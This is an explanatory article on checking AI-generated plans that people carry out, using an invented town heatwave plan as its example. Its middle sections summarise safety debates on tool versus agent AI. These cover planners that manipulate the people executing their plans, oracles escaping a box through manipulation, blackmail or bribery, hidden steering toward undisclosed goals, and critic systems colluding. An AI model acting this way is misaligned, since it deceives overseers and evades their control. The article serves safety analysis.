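# Checking AI-generated plans that people will carry out

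## What is being checked when an AI plans and people act?

Some AI systems propose a plan and leave people to carry it out. A clinical team gives the treatment, an official applies the policy, or a laboratory runs the experiments, and the system affects the world only through what these people do with its text. Work on checking such plans draws on automated planning, a branch of computer science that defines exactly what makes a plan valid, and on research into how people supervise machines. Regulators rely on that supervision. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that what oversight should involve is usually left unspecified.

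Planners of this kind exist, but few local governments have one. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiPlanAgent*, describe a system from Shanghai that turns a short report of an outbreak into a list of tasks for health staff. FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project* explored using generative AI to help American communities write plans for reducing disaster risk. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, counted 1,179 AI products with some use in emergencies, only 12 per cent of them for preparedness. They concluded that most state and local emergency offices in the United States are still in the earliest stages of adopting AI.

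### The parts of a plan

In automated planning, a plan solves a problem with five parts, which the survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) writes as (S, A, T, s_init, S_goal). S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of available actions, and T is a transition function that gives the state resulting from an action taken in a given state. s_init is the starting state, and S_goal is the set of states that count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions a_0, a_1, … a_(n−1) that leads from s_init to a final state s_n in S_goal, where each state follows from the one before by s_(i+1) = T(s_i, a_i). A second survey, *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), states the same idea through preconditions, which must hold before an action can be taken. The first action's preconditions must hold in the starting state, and each later action's must hold in the state left by the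 previous action, until the plan reaches the goal. For example, a delivery truck has to reach the warehouse before anyone can load it there.

Given T, a computer can run the sequence and compute where it ends. But nobody can write down T for plans that people carry out, such as a function that gives the state of a town after a nurse has telephoned several hundred pensioners. People also meet surprises, and a fixed sequence cannot adapt to them. A plan here therefore means a sequence of actions intended to lead from the present situation to a stated goal, with any conditions for changing course. Verification means establishing that the plan would reach its goal without unacceptable effects.

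Take a town whose health department asks an AI system to draft a heatwave plan.

| Part of the plan | In the heatwave plan |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | A forecast of five very hot days; 600 residents over 75 who live alone; two public buildings with air conditioning |
| Goal | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions from heat |
| Steps | Open the library and the sports hall as cooling centres; telephone each of the 600 every day; hand out water at four points |
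| Conditions each step needs | Staff and power at both buildings; correct telephone numbers; enough water in store |
| Conditions for changing course | After two unanswered calls, a nurse visits; if the warning rises a level, the centres stay open overnight; when the warning ends, staff stand down |

The town is invented, but its measures are ordinary. *Heat–health action plans* (2026), guidance from the World Health Organization's European office, recommends telephone calls and home visits to people at risk and suggests libraries and community centres as cooling spaces. It also calls for a table that lists, for every warning level, the minimum measures, who is responsible, the timing, and the criteria for starting and stopping. In the Shanghai system, Mao and colleagues similarly store each possible action with a trigger condition, a work requirement, a responsible party and a time limit.

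A prediction or a risk score is a claim about what is or will be the case, whereas a plan is a claim about what will happen if people act in a certain way. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads head scans and reports the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist can compare that probability with the scan, and further tests will usually settle the question. People see the result only of the plan they adopt. If the town opens the library, nobody will learn how many people would have come to the school. In practice, a prediction can become part of a plan. A score that ranks the 600 residents by heat risk is a prediction until the department decides to telephone only the top 200. After that, a mistake in the score can mean that somebody doesn't get a call.

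A planner like the heatwave planner is decision support, which means software that recommends an action to a person who keeps the formal power to decide. It is not an agent, a system that carries out its own steps through software or machines. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) arranges AI systems by the authority that people delegate to them, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. The heatwave planner is at the recommendation end, but moving it to the other end can take little engineering. If it were connected to the town's telephone system, it could make the calls itself.

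### Who plans, who reviews, who acts

The planner is the AI system that proposes the plan. The reviewer is the person or body that accepts, changes or rejects the plan before anyone uses it. An executor is a person who carries out some or all of it. The people affected, here mostly the older residents, may have had no say in any of this.

Real organisations divide the work more finely. WHO lists authors, coordinators, communicators, monitors who watch the thresholds, activators who trigger the warning, implementers, and people who evaluate the plan afterwards. An AI that drafts the document takes over much of the authors' work and leaves the rest to people. According to the guidance, one person may hold several of these functions at local level. In a small town, the head of public health might approve the plan, activate it and telephone residents herself. This can help, since she may know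 that the telephone list is two years old, but it also means that nobody else has checked the plan.

In larger organizations, different people may hold these roles. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person who operates an AI system may not be the person who oversees it, and that a team may share oversight. Someone carrying out the plan may then see only part of it. For example, a volunteer who has only thirty names and a script cannot tell that all four water points are on the south side of the river. The driver who delivers the water may know about a closed bridge that the reviewer, who has the whole plan, doesn't know about. The knowledge needed to find a flaw can be spread among people who have no authority to stop the plan.

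According to Gaube and colleagues, intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. The affected residents usually have neither the means nor the responsibility, and those left off the list will probably never learn that it existed. Zhu and Cai distinguish them from both the operator and the institution that delegates the task, and argue that they need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy.

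### Three ways for it to go wrong

The plan may be wrong. Suppose the cooling centres close at six in the evening, but the danger to people in top-floor flats comes from hot nights. Residents would still die even if staff followed the plan exactly. The mistake might be in any part of the plan, such as an out-of-date register, a goal measured by hospital admissions but not deaths at home, or a step that depends on conditions that do not hold.

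A plan may also serve an undisclosed purpose. Suppose the draft directs all water purchases to one supplier because someone who configured the system has a stake in that firm. The residents still get their water, each step is reasonable on its own, and a reviewer who asks only whether the plan will protect people from heat can truthfully answer yes. This is hidden steering, which is influence that moves people toward an end they have not been told about and would not have chosen. A check on effectiveness may miss it because the plan can still work.

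The people carrying out a plan may also depart from it. Staff may make the calls only in the morning, or record an unanswered call as a contact. This difference between what a plan calls for and what people do is called slippage, and it can help as well as harm. A nurse who thinks the closing time is absurd and keeps the library open until midnight is departing from the plan, but may save a life.

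A reviewer cannot tell which of these cases occurred by looking only at results. A summer without heat deaths may mean that the plan was good, that staff quietly repaired a bad one, or that the weather cooled. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which tests software agents, addresses a similar problem by scoring plan quality and plan adherence separately. A language model scores quality from the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, without information about what happened afterwards. The agents in that study carry out their own plans, so the parallel with a health department is loose. But checking a health department's plan also requires judging the plan as it stood when people adopted it and separately finding out what they then did.

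### Where checks can fall

The earliest check comes before there is a plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned jointly with it, watched it run, and reviewed what it had produced. The first two happen before the agent acts. The town could do the same by telling the planner which buildings it may use and revising the draft with it. Reviewing finished work carries over less well, because developers often took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and a heatwave plan has no test suite.

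Most people think of checking as approval, and what the reviewer is given to look at makes a difference. For automated changes to computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes giving the reviewer a fixed bundle: the proposed change, its preconditions, the checks already completed, a plan for a staged rollout, the triggers and steps for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence. Most of this would also work for the town's heatwave plan. The town could ask for proof that the sports hall has backup power, or try the telephone script on twenty residents in May. Undoing the plan would be harder than restoring a network's earlier settings, because the town can't go back and respond differently to a heatwave that has passed. The paper adds that a good bundle does not guarantee good approval decisions.

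Checks during execution depend on someone having the authority to change course. WHO asks for a decision path that names who receives a warning, who confirms or authorises activation, and who decides to escalate or stand down, including at night, on weekends and on public holidays. The people carrying out the plan are also a check if they have someone to report problems to, such as when a caller finds that one phone number in five doesn't work.

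For checks made afterwards, WHO distinguishes monitoring, which tracks whether people carried out the planned measures, from evaluation, which assesses whether the measures worked, for whom, and with what unintended effects. Monitoring would reveal slippage, and evaluation may reveal that the plan was wrong, though a season late. An undisclosed goal could also come to light at this stage, but only if somebody thinks to compare the water supplier's prices.

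### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Two rates measure how good a reviewer is. The catch rate is the share of flawed plans that she stops or corrects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound plans that she rejects. Suppose she reviews 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed, with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false rejection rate of 5 per cent.

| | Gets through | Stopped or corrected | Total |
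|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound plans | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

She approves 40 flawed plans and rejects 45 sound ones. In general, with N plans, a flawed share p, a catch rate c and a false rejection rate f, N × p × (1 − c) flawed plans get through and N × (1 − p) × f sound plans are lost. Her checking reduces the flawed share of the plans in use from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent of the 895 she approves.

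A reviewer who instead rejected 10.5 per cent of plans at random, without reading them, would also approve 895 on average. About 90 of those would be flawed, the same 10 per cent as before review. Someone who knows only that a human approved the plan, or even that humans approve 89.5 per cent of plans, cannot tell the two reviewers apart. Human approval is weak evidence that a plan is sound unless both rates are known. The catch rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects every plan also catches every flawed one.

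The same two rates also give very different results when the share of flawed plans changes. If only 10 plans in 1,000 are flawed, the first reviewer stops 6 of them and rejects about 50 sound ones, so nearly nine in ten of her objections are mistaken. Colleagues may well treat her as an obstacle. The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A flawed heatwave plan can kill people, and so can rejecting a sound one three days before the heat if the town has nothing to put in its place.

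Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It lowers the catch rate and often the false rejection rate too, so a biased review can easily look like one that is working well. If the catch rate drops to 20 per cent and the false rejection rate to 1 per cent, the reviewer approves 971 plans and rejects only 9 sound ones, but the number of flawed plans in use doubles to 80. How far real clinicians and officials behave this way has to be measured.

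Trials of planners do not always include that measurement. Mao and colleagues tested their system with 25 public health professionals, and a panel of three experts scored the plans by the share of guideline-required actions they contained. Manual plans averaged 68.7 per cent and took 24.5 minutes; the system's second drafts averaged 82.4 per cent and took 1.5 minutes. The second drafts were clearly more complete, but on average they still lacked about 18 per cent of the required actions. They also drew on simulated expert feedback, so the trial gives neither rate for a human reviewer. Nobody carried out the plans either. Reading a plan properly could easily take longer than the 1.5 minutes needed to produce it.

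A single catch rate can also hide the fact that a reviewer misses one kind of flaw entirely. Suppose 65 of the 100 flawed plans contain plain mistakes, such as a centre with no staff, and the other 35 serve an undisclosed purpose. A reviewer who catches 60 of the plans with plain mistakes and none of the others has the same 60 per cent catch rate as before.

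## Does leaving the acting to people make a powerful planner safe?

A flawed plan that gets past a reviewer does no harm until people act on it. Some writers on AI risk have concluded that even a planner far more capable than its users would be reasonably safe if it could only make suggestions. Others think this restriction changes very little. Much depends on what makes the planner prefer one plan to another, and on whether the people carrying out the plan understand what they are doing.

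### Tool AI and oracle AI

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that leaving the acting to people is safer in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He gave the example of Google Maps, which he described as considering several routes, scoring them on factors such as distance and traffic, and displaying the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool, and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then shows the user A, its likely effects and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent carries out A. Programmers can build either version if they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which he thought was possible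 in nearly all modern software.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive people. It might misread a question and rank the wrong plan first, but it would have no aim that a misleading explanation could serve. He also distrusted any complex plan that people launch without feedback. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the argument that an all-powerful agent's goals were safe. With a tool, people could experiment first and then ask again.

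In the town with the heatwave plan, staff would need time to open two buildings and telephone 600 people, so somebody might notice a mistake before they finished. Staff could also ask why the planner chose the library over the school, or refuse to carry out the plan. *Tools versus agents*, a short post about Karnofsky's proposal, imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. People who saw both plans would reject the first.

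A related idea is oracle AI, which can answer questions or propose plans but cannot act directly. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed such systems in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*. Karnofsky objected that they took an oracle to be an agent with goals, trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no goals. If a planner does have goals, it can pursue them through its text. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list ways an oracle might escape even a perfect box: manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, or answers whose side effects lead to its release.

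Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had already argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes him as saying that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and choose among possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to address the analogy to ordinary software.

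Yudkowsky's longer reply, later in 2012, focused on how a tool would find and explain its plans. Karnofsky had sketched a loop that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that no general planner can try every action, so the plan it finds also depends on how it searches. Explaining the plan is difficult too. A chess program's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of move sequences, so any explanation that a person can read leaves nearly everything out. The designer then has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. If explanations are scored by the results they lead to, a false explanation that leads people to a good result scores well. For example, a heatwave planner scored on deaths avoided would score higher by exaggerating the danger if frightened residents drink more water.

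This reply left open the possibility that passing a plan through people gains something. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought about what human approval gains, and how much, but had made little progress in stating it precisely.

### Plans that people only read

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky returned to the question in an online discussion moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo thought that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic, or less directed at achieving goals. He suggested a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He gave the example of a superintelligence designing microscopic machines, which could send DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or have a person read its output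 and retype it into an email. The laboratory would make the same thing either way, so he asked how involving a person would make the system safer.

Someone who retypes a sequence she can't interpret only adds a delay. The head of public health is better able to judge the heatwave plan, because she knows what a cooling centre is and what happens when one closes early. Yudkowsky's example is convincing when the people carrying out a plan don't understand its steps, but much less so when they do. How well people can check plans that are better than the ones they would make themselves is a separate question.

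Ngo guessed part of Yudkowsky's answer about the criterion. If developers train a planner by giving feedback on its plans, they select for plans that get good feedback, which may not be good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this would still select for a consequence, which is that people press "approve". But he thought a problem would remain even if the developers avoided this and got exactly what they asked for, because the planner would still produce plans that led to high-scoring outcomes when people followed them. He calls this consequentialism, by which he means choosing actions for their results, rather than the moral theory of that name. In his view, planning is inherently consequentialist because a plan is a path through time to a chosen outcome, whoever carries it out.

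Ngo then refined his proposal to a planner that takes a situation and a goal as inputs. Given a situation that does not exist, it returns a plan that would work there. Ngo thought this was different from a system trying to achieve goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky agreed that it was coherent to try to build such a planner, and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system concerned only with hypothetical problems, much as natural selection for reproduction did not produce people who care only about reproduction. A plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in an imagined situation might do the same to the real ones. Anyone can also give the planner a real situation, as the health department does when it enters its own forecast and list of residents.

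Soares expected some readers to object that this planner would still only describe plans, while a dangerous agent would carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being such an agent, meaning that somebody could add a single instruction that runs whatever the planner writes.

Ngo next distinguished the cooperative parts of a plan, which help the person carrying it out, from the adversarial parts, which work against that person. In the heatwave plan, the staff rota would be cooperative, while a sentence written to discourage a nurse from asking about the water supplier would be adversarial. Ngo did not think the two parts were separable or different in kind, but he thought the right training could make one much larger than the other. For example, developers could train a planner to give only a short,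 high-level description, leaving less room for details that manipulate the reader. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good parts. He saw no reason to expect the AI's internal workings to separate solving the problem from manipulating the executor as sharply as people might. He also did not think brevity helped much, because the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A one-line program can safely print an instruction to save the world, but finding a short plan that would actually do it, and that people could not have found themselves, would require a deep understanding of many complicated things.

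Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner, somewhat beyond human ability, that spends 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought.

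They were partly talking about different systems. Ngo was asking about systems just capable enough to make plans and do research beyond human ability, whereas Yudkowsky had in mind systems that could carry out a task powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. He readily agreed that people could already build systems that outperform humans at quite a few tasks without a search general enough even to attempt a takeover. They disagreed about whether skill at planning brings skill at manipulation. Yudkowsky argued by analogy that a system that learns to drive red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward a system designing nanotechnology would get from modelling humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that humans gained the ability to build nuclear reactors through skills that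 evolution had favoured for other reasons, such as making handaxes and outwitting other people, and not by being rewarded for building reactors.

Ngo's test is good, but its result is discouraging for planners whose plans people carry out. A system that designs molecules might gain little from understanding people, but a heatwave planner has to predict whether pensioners will answer the phone, whether volunteers will turn up and what will persuade someone to leave a hot flat. Training a system to make such plans rewards knowledge of people from the start, and that knowledge would also be useful for manipulating them.

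### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle to make manipulation useless, however capable the oracle is. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get it released and earn it the maximum reward.

1. People ask for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as the number of hospital admissions for heat next week.
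2. The oracle writes down an answer, o.
3. Occasionally, by chance, an erasure event occurs. Nobody ever reads o. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and gives the oracle a reward.
4. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and is off before anyone reads its answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which means the oracle's expected score is highest when it reports the expected value of F. If F has mean m and variance v when an erasure occurs, the expected score under this rule is then −v − (m − o)². The oracle cannot change m or v, because nobody reads its answer when an erasure occurs, so it does best by setting its answer o equal to m. It gains no reward by trying to persuade a reader, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer.

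Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, which is the drawback of this design. A forecaster rewarded for accurate public forecasts could announce 10.5 for the same company and be exactly right, because the announcement would raise the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

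This arrangement suits predictions because the predicted quantity takes some value even if nobody reads the answer. Some number of residents will be admitted to hospital next week whether or not the town has seen a forecast. A plan, however, produces a result only if somebody carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. They can do this without seeing the answer because the question names the treatment. But if the oracle wrote the plan, staff have to read it to carry it out, and the oracle can again gain by influencing them. Having machines carry out the unread plan would give the oracle the power to act, which the box was meant to prevent.

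The town could avoid part of this problem by writing several plans itself and asking the oracle to predict the number of deaths under each. After an erasure, the town would pick one plan at random, carry it out and score only the prediction for that plan. But the oracle would then only compare human plans, not invent new ones, and the town would sometimes have to use a plan it did not think was best.

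For choosing from a list, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can give only answers that people already believe to be safe. In their example, the oracle chooses a research project to fund. The funder backs that project and another picked at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. People do read this oracle's answer, so the oracle may partly cause the success it predicts, for instance by attracting better researchers to the project.

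The design is also hard to extend to long plans. If answers of up to 5 bits are safe, one oracle can choose among 32 options. Two such oracles can together specify 1,024, but two safe answers may be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second. A heatwave plan several pages long contains thousands of bits, and nobody can score its first paragraph before reading the rest.

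### Dividing the work among several systems

One could stop relying on a single planner instead of changing the reward. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational agent. In a later essay, he proposed an "open agency model", in which generative models take a goal as a prompt and produce a variety of plans. Separate critics compare the plans and help people choose one. Others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, and independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise it. Drexler has AI agents do much of this last work, but in the heatwave town the staff would do it.

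Most of the plans generated under this approach are discarded. If a generative model produces a plan that covertly favours a water supplier, that plan has to get past critics and compete with drafts that don't favour the supplier. Drexler also expects separate roles and small steps to make failures less catastrophic, so the approach does not depend on every system in it being perfectly aligned with what people want.

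The main difficulty is whether the critics are independent. Drexler says that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that large, very capable AI models could fill any or all of those roles. Suppose each of three critics catches 60 per cent of flawed plans, and one objection is enough to reject a plan. If their mistakes are independent, 6.4 per cent of flawed plans get past all three, but 40 per cent do if the critics are copies of one model and make identical mistakes. Independent critics also reject more sound plans. Three with separate false rejection rates of 5 per cent would together reject about 14 per cent. And if the planner and its critics shared an undisclosed goal, they could cooperate as Armstrong and O'Rourke feared two oracles might.

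Drexler himself expects people to be able to interpret the plans only partly, though he adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Under his model, someone else could still build a dangerous agent, and he accepts that preventing this may take human coordination that is difficult to achieve.

### Building a predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, return to the idea of an AI with no goals, but unlike Karnofsky, they do not expect one to arise by default. Their proposed Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty. To stop goals from emerging, the designers would use a fixed training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, and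 might allow only counterfactual questions.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an action causes various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. The same check could be applied to a plan for people, by estimating how likely it is that somebody dies if the cooling centres close at six. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a later version of the design that adds "consequence-invariant training", which is meant to remove any incentive for the predictor to manipulate people or conceal information to bring about a preferred outcome. The design also separates statements from facts. If a company announces that its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and treats the product's safety as an open question. It would treat a water supplier's assurance that it has enough stock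 the same way.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this approach an architectural bet that putting growing capability into explanation and prediction will reduce deception and power-seeking. It is a bet partly because it is hard to prove that neural networks are safe.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) disputes the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. Its theorems show that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. The paper also questions the need for the untrusted system if the Scientist AI guarding it is about as capable. It raises a similar objection to a suggestion by Bengio and colleagues that one Scientist AI could propose experiments and a stronger one could judge their safety, because the need for the second system is unclear if the design is trustworthy. The theorems rule out a guarantee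 for filters of this kind, but they do not establish what share of ordinary flawed plans a good predictor would catch, and a catch rate well below 100 per cent could still be useful.

One answer to the question about using the untrusted system is that a predictor does not search for plans. In the example in *AI Safety*, a separate agentic component proposes a software patch, and the predictor forecasts what the patch would do. To get plans from the predictor alone, somebody would have to write a loop that runs the predictor on thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. That is essentially Karnofsky's tool, and Yudkowsky's question about the criterion applies again. An honest predictor would still be an improvement, because people could ask it about any side effect they thought of, but they would remain exposed to side effects they hadn't thought of.

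### Present planners and far stronger ones

Karnofsky's account fits a route planner well but a language model less well, because developers usually train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This training already creates pressure towards plans that win approval, even without superintelligence or a hidden goal. Language models also know a good deal about people because, as Drexler notes, learning to predict text gives them a model of the world that includes how agents behave. Experiments are needed to find out whether this leads to plans that steer their readers.

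Yudkowsky's point about the single line of code also applies now. Karnofsky expected tools to remain the normal form of software, but by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that plan and act for themselves. An early reader of Karnofsky's argument had predicted this, reasoning that agents are faster and more capable, in a comment preserved in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* refers to the same pressure. The slowness of people is a safeguard, but a busy health department will be tempted to save time by letting the AI act instead, and the town would then lose the protection of human execution.

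The arguments about lethal plans assume much more. They need a planner that can find a catastrophic plan and hide what that plan does, and executors with the means to carry it out. Even a very capable heatwave planner would struggle to cause a catastrophe with telephone calls and bottled water. The harm it could do is limited by what the staff are able and willing to do, and they understand most of the steps. Human execution offers less protection in laboratory work, because a technician may order a DNA sequence without knowing its function. When people take powerful steps they don't understand, their involvement adds little safety beyond delay, and a sufficiently capable planner could exploit that.

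Refusing a plan also becomes harder as AI planners improve. A department that has used twenty good plans and let its own planning staff go will struggle to turn down the next one three days before a heatwave, even if the head of public health has doubts.

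## Is a plan easier to check than to make?

The head of public health can act on her doubts about a plan only if she can find out whether they are justified. If checking a plan is much easier than making one, she can oversee a planner far more capable than she is. Research on automated planning has produced exact results on this question, and they mostly show that checking is easier. But these results assume a complete and correct description of the world, which nobody has for a heatwave.

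### Checking a plan against a model

In classical planning, the simplest branch of automated planning, only the plan's actions change the world, and every action has one known result. A model of the world lists the facts that are currently true. An action can be taken only if its preconditions are on this list, and its effects add facts to the list or remove them.

In a short version of the heatwave plan, the list initially contains four facts: the town has a heat warning, the library has power, the staff have a register of residents, and one load of water is in storage. The goal is for the library to be open, for water to be in the library, and for residents to know where to go.

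| Step | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call in the staff | Heat warning | Staff on duty | None |
| 2. Open the library | Staff on duty; power at the library | Library open | None |
| 3. Deliver the water to the library | Library open; water in store | Water at the library | Water in store |
| 4. Telephone the residents | Staff on duty; register; library open | Residents know where to go | None |

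The warning is on the list, so the town can take step 1, which adds "staff on duty". Step 2 needs that fact and the power supply, and both are on the list. Step 3 adds water at the library and removes the water in store. Step 4 also has what it needs, and afterwards the list contains all three parts of the goal, so the plan is valid. If the planner added a fifth step, delivering water to the sports hall, the check would fail there and show that the step needs water in store, which step 3 removed.

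A computer can check a plan with very little computation. *SAGE* (2026) describes a checker for the plans of a simulated household robot. The checker consists of about 250 lines of handwritten rules and uses no language model. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Finding a plan is much more work than checking it. A ten-step plan needs ten of these checks, plus one to confirm that it reaches the goal. But if there are 20 possible actions at each step, there are 20^10, or about 10^13, possible ten-step sequences. A computer that tried a million sequences a second would need almost four months to try them all. Planning programs skip most of the hopeless sequences, but no known method does this efficiently for every problem.

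Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in propositional STRIPS, a standard way of writing planning problems with true-or-false facts. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed for such problems grows exponentially with their size. Checking a plan can also take far too long, even if the time is only proportional to the plan's length, because the shortest plan for some problems is exponentially long.

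Checking also becomes harder when a plan has to follow a prescribed structure. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the planner starts with a broad task and breaks it down by approved methods until only actions are left. The checker has to decide whether a list of actions could have come from the original task this way. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo) proves that this is NP-complete even for very simple problems, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher) shows that some restrictions on the methods make the check easier.

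Suppose a health ministry lists the approved ways to protect isolated residents, and a town wants to know whether its plan of forty actions complies. One water delivery might count towards any of several tasks, so there may be a great many ways to match actions to tasks. The answer to an NP problem is quick to confirm given the right evidence, which here is the matching. The town should therefore ask the planner to label each action with the task it serves.

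### What a valid plan can still get wrong

The plan in the table counts as valid even if half the phone numbers in the register are wrong, because the checker does not test the starting facts. It also does not test whether people will know where to go once they have been telephoned. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) shows the value and limits of formal checks. A sound validator stops every invalid plan, however often the language model writes one, because it does not rely on the model's judgement. But a safeguard that filters a machine's actions as it runs can block only the violations that its model of the world predicts.

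Side effects are easy to leave out of a formal model. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and had to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked the way to the bowl. This plan would have passed a check against a formal model that listed "drawer open" as the only effect of the first step.

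The goal can be wrong as well. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested how well six language models translate the informal goals of video game testers into PDDL, the usual formal language for planning problems. All six were right more than 92 per cent of the time, and the best was right 96 per cent of the time. Ambiguous wording caused some of the failures. If the translation is wrong, a validator can correctly find that a plan meets the formal goal even though the plan doesn't do what the person asked for.

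A valid plan may be a poor one, even with the right goal and facts. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. On tasks where the language models never produced an invalid plan, the search program scored 9.8 points higher. Where later steps depended heavily on earlier ones, much of the gap came from plans that passed validation but had extra or misordered steps.

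Other people's reactions are particularly hard to model. A charity that usually visits older residents might hear about the town's telephone calls and stop visiting. Residents might buy all the bottled water in the shops after a caller mentions a shortage. Some effects also take years to appear. If the town raises false alarms this summer, people may ignore its calls the next time, but someone checking this summer's plan only against this summer's goal would not count that as a fault.

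### Why a complete plan becomes too long to review

The plan in the table is short because its model leaves out what real staff would learn while carrying it out. If they might observe one of three things after each of ten steps, such as few, some or most residents answering the phone, a plan that covered every case would have three branches after the first step, nine after the second and 3^10, or 59,049, after the tenth. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of those 59,049 branches would need about 25 working weeks. With four possible observations at each step, there would be more than a million branches.

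Planners use rules to shorten plans with many branches. The rule "After two unanswered calls, a nurse visits" covers thousands of branches in one line. A reviewer can read it in seconds, but she still has to think of situations where it would work badly, such as a day when 200 people don't answer and only four nurses are on duty.

Research plans are harder to shorten in this way, because a biologist chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last one. A plan that covered every result she might get would quickly become too large to write, let alone review. The usual solution is to let her choose the next experiment based on the results, which means that anyone who approves the plan is also approving her judgement.

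This is reasonable when the reviewer knows the biologist. It is riskier when the instruction is to ask the AI again, because the reviewer is approving advice that does not exist yet. If the heatwave plan requires staff to follow the planner's updated instructions each morning, a reviewer who approves it in May has checked very little of what staff will do in July.

### How well language models plan and check plans

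In 2023, language models were poor planners. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 failed even on problems that people could easily solve. GPT-4 did better in Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks between stacks, but failed when the puzzle's ordinary words were disguised.

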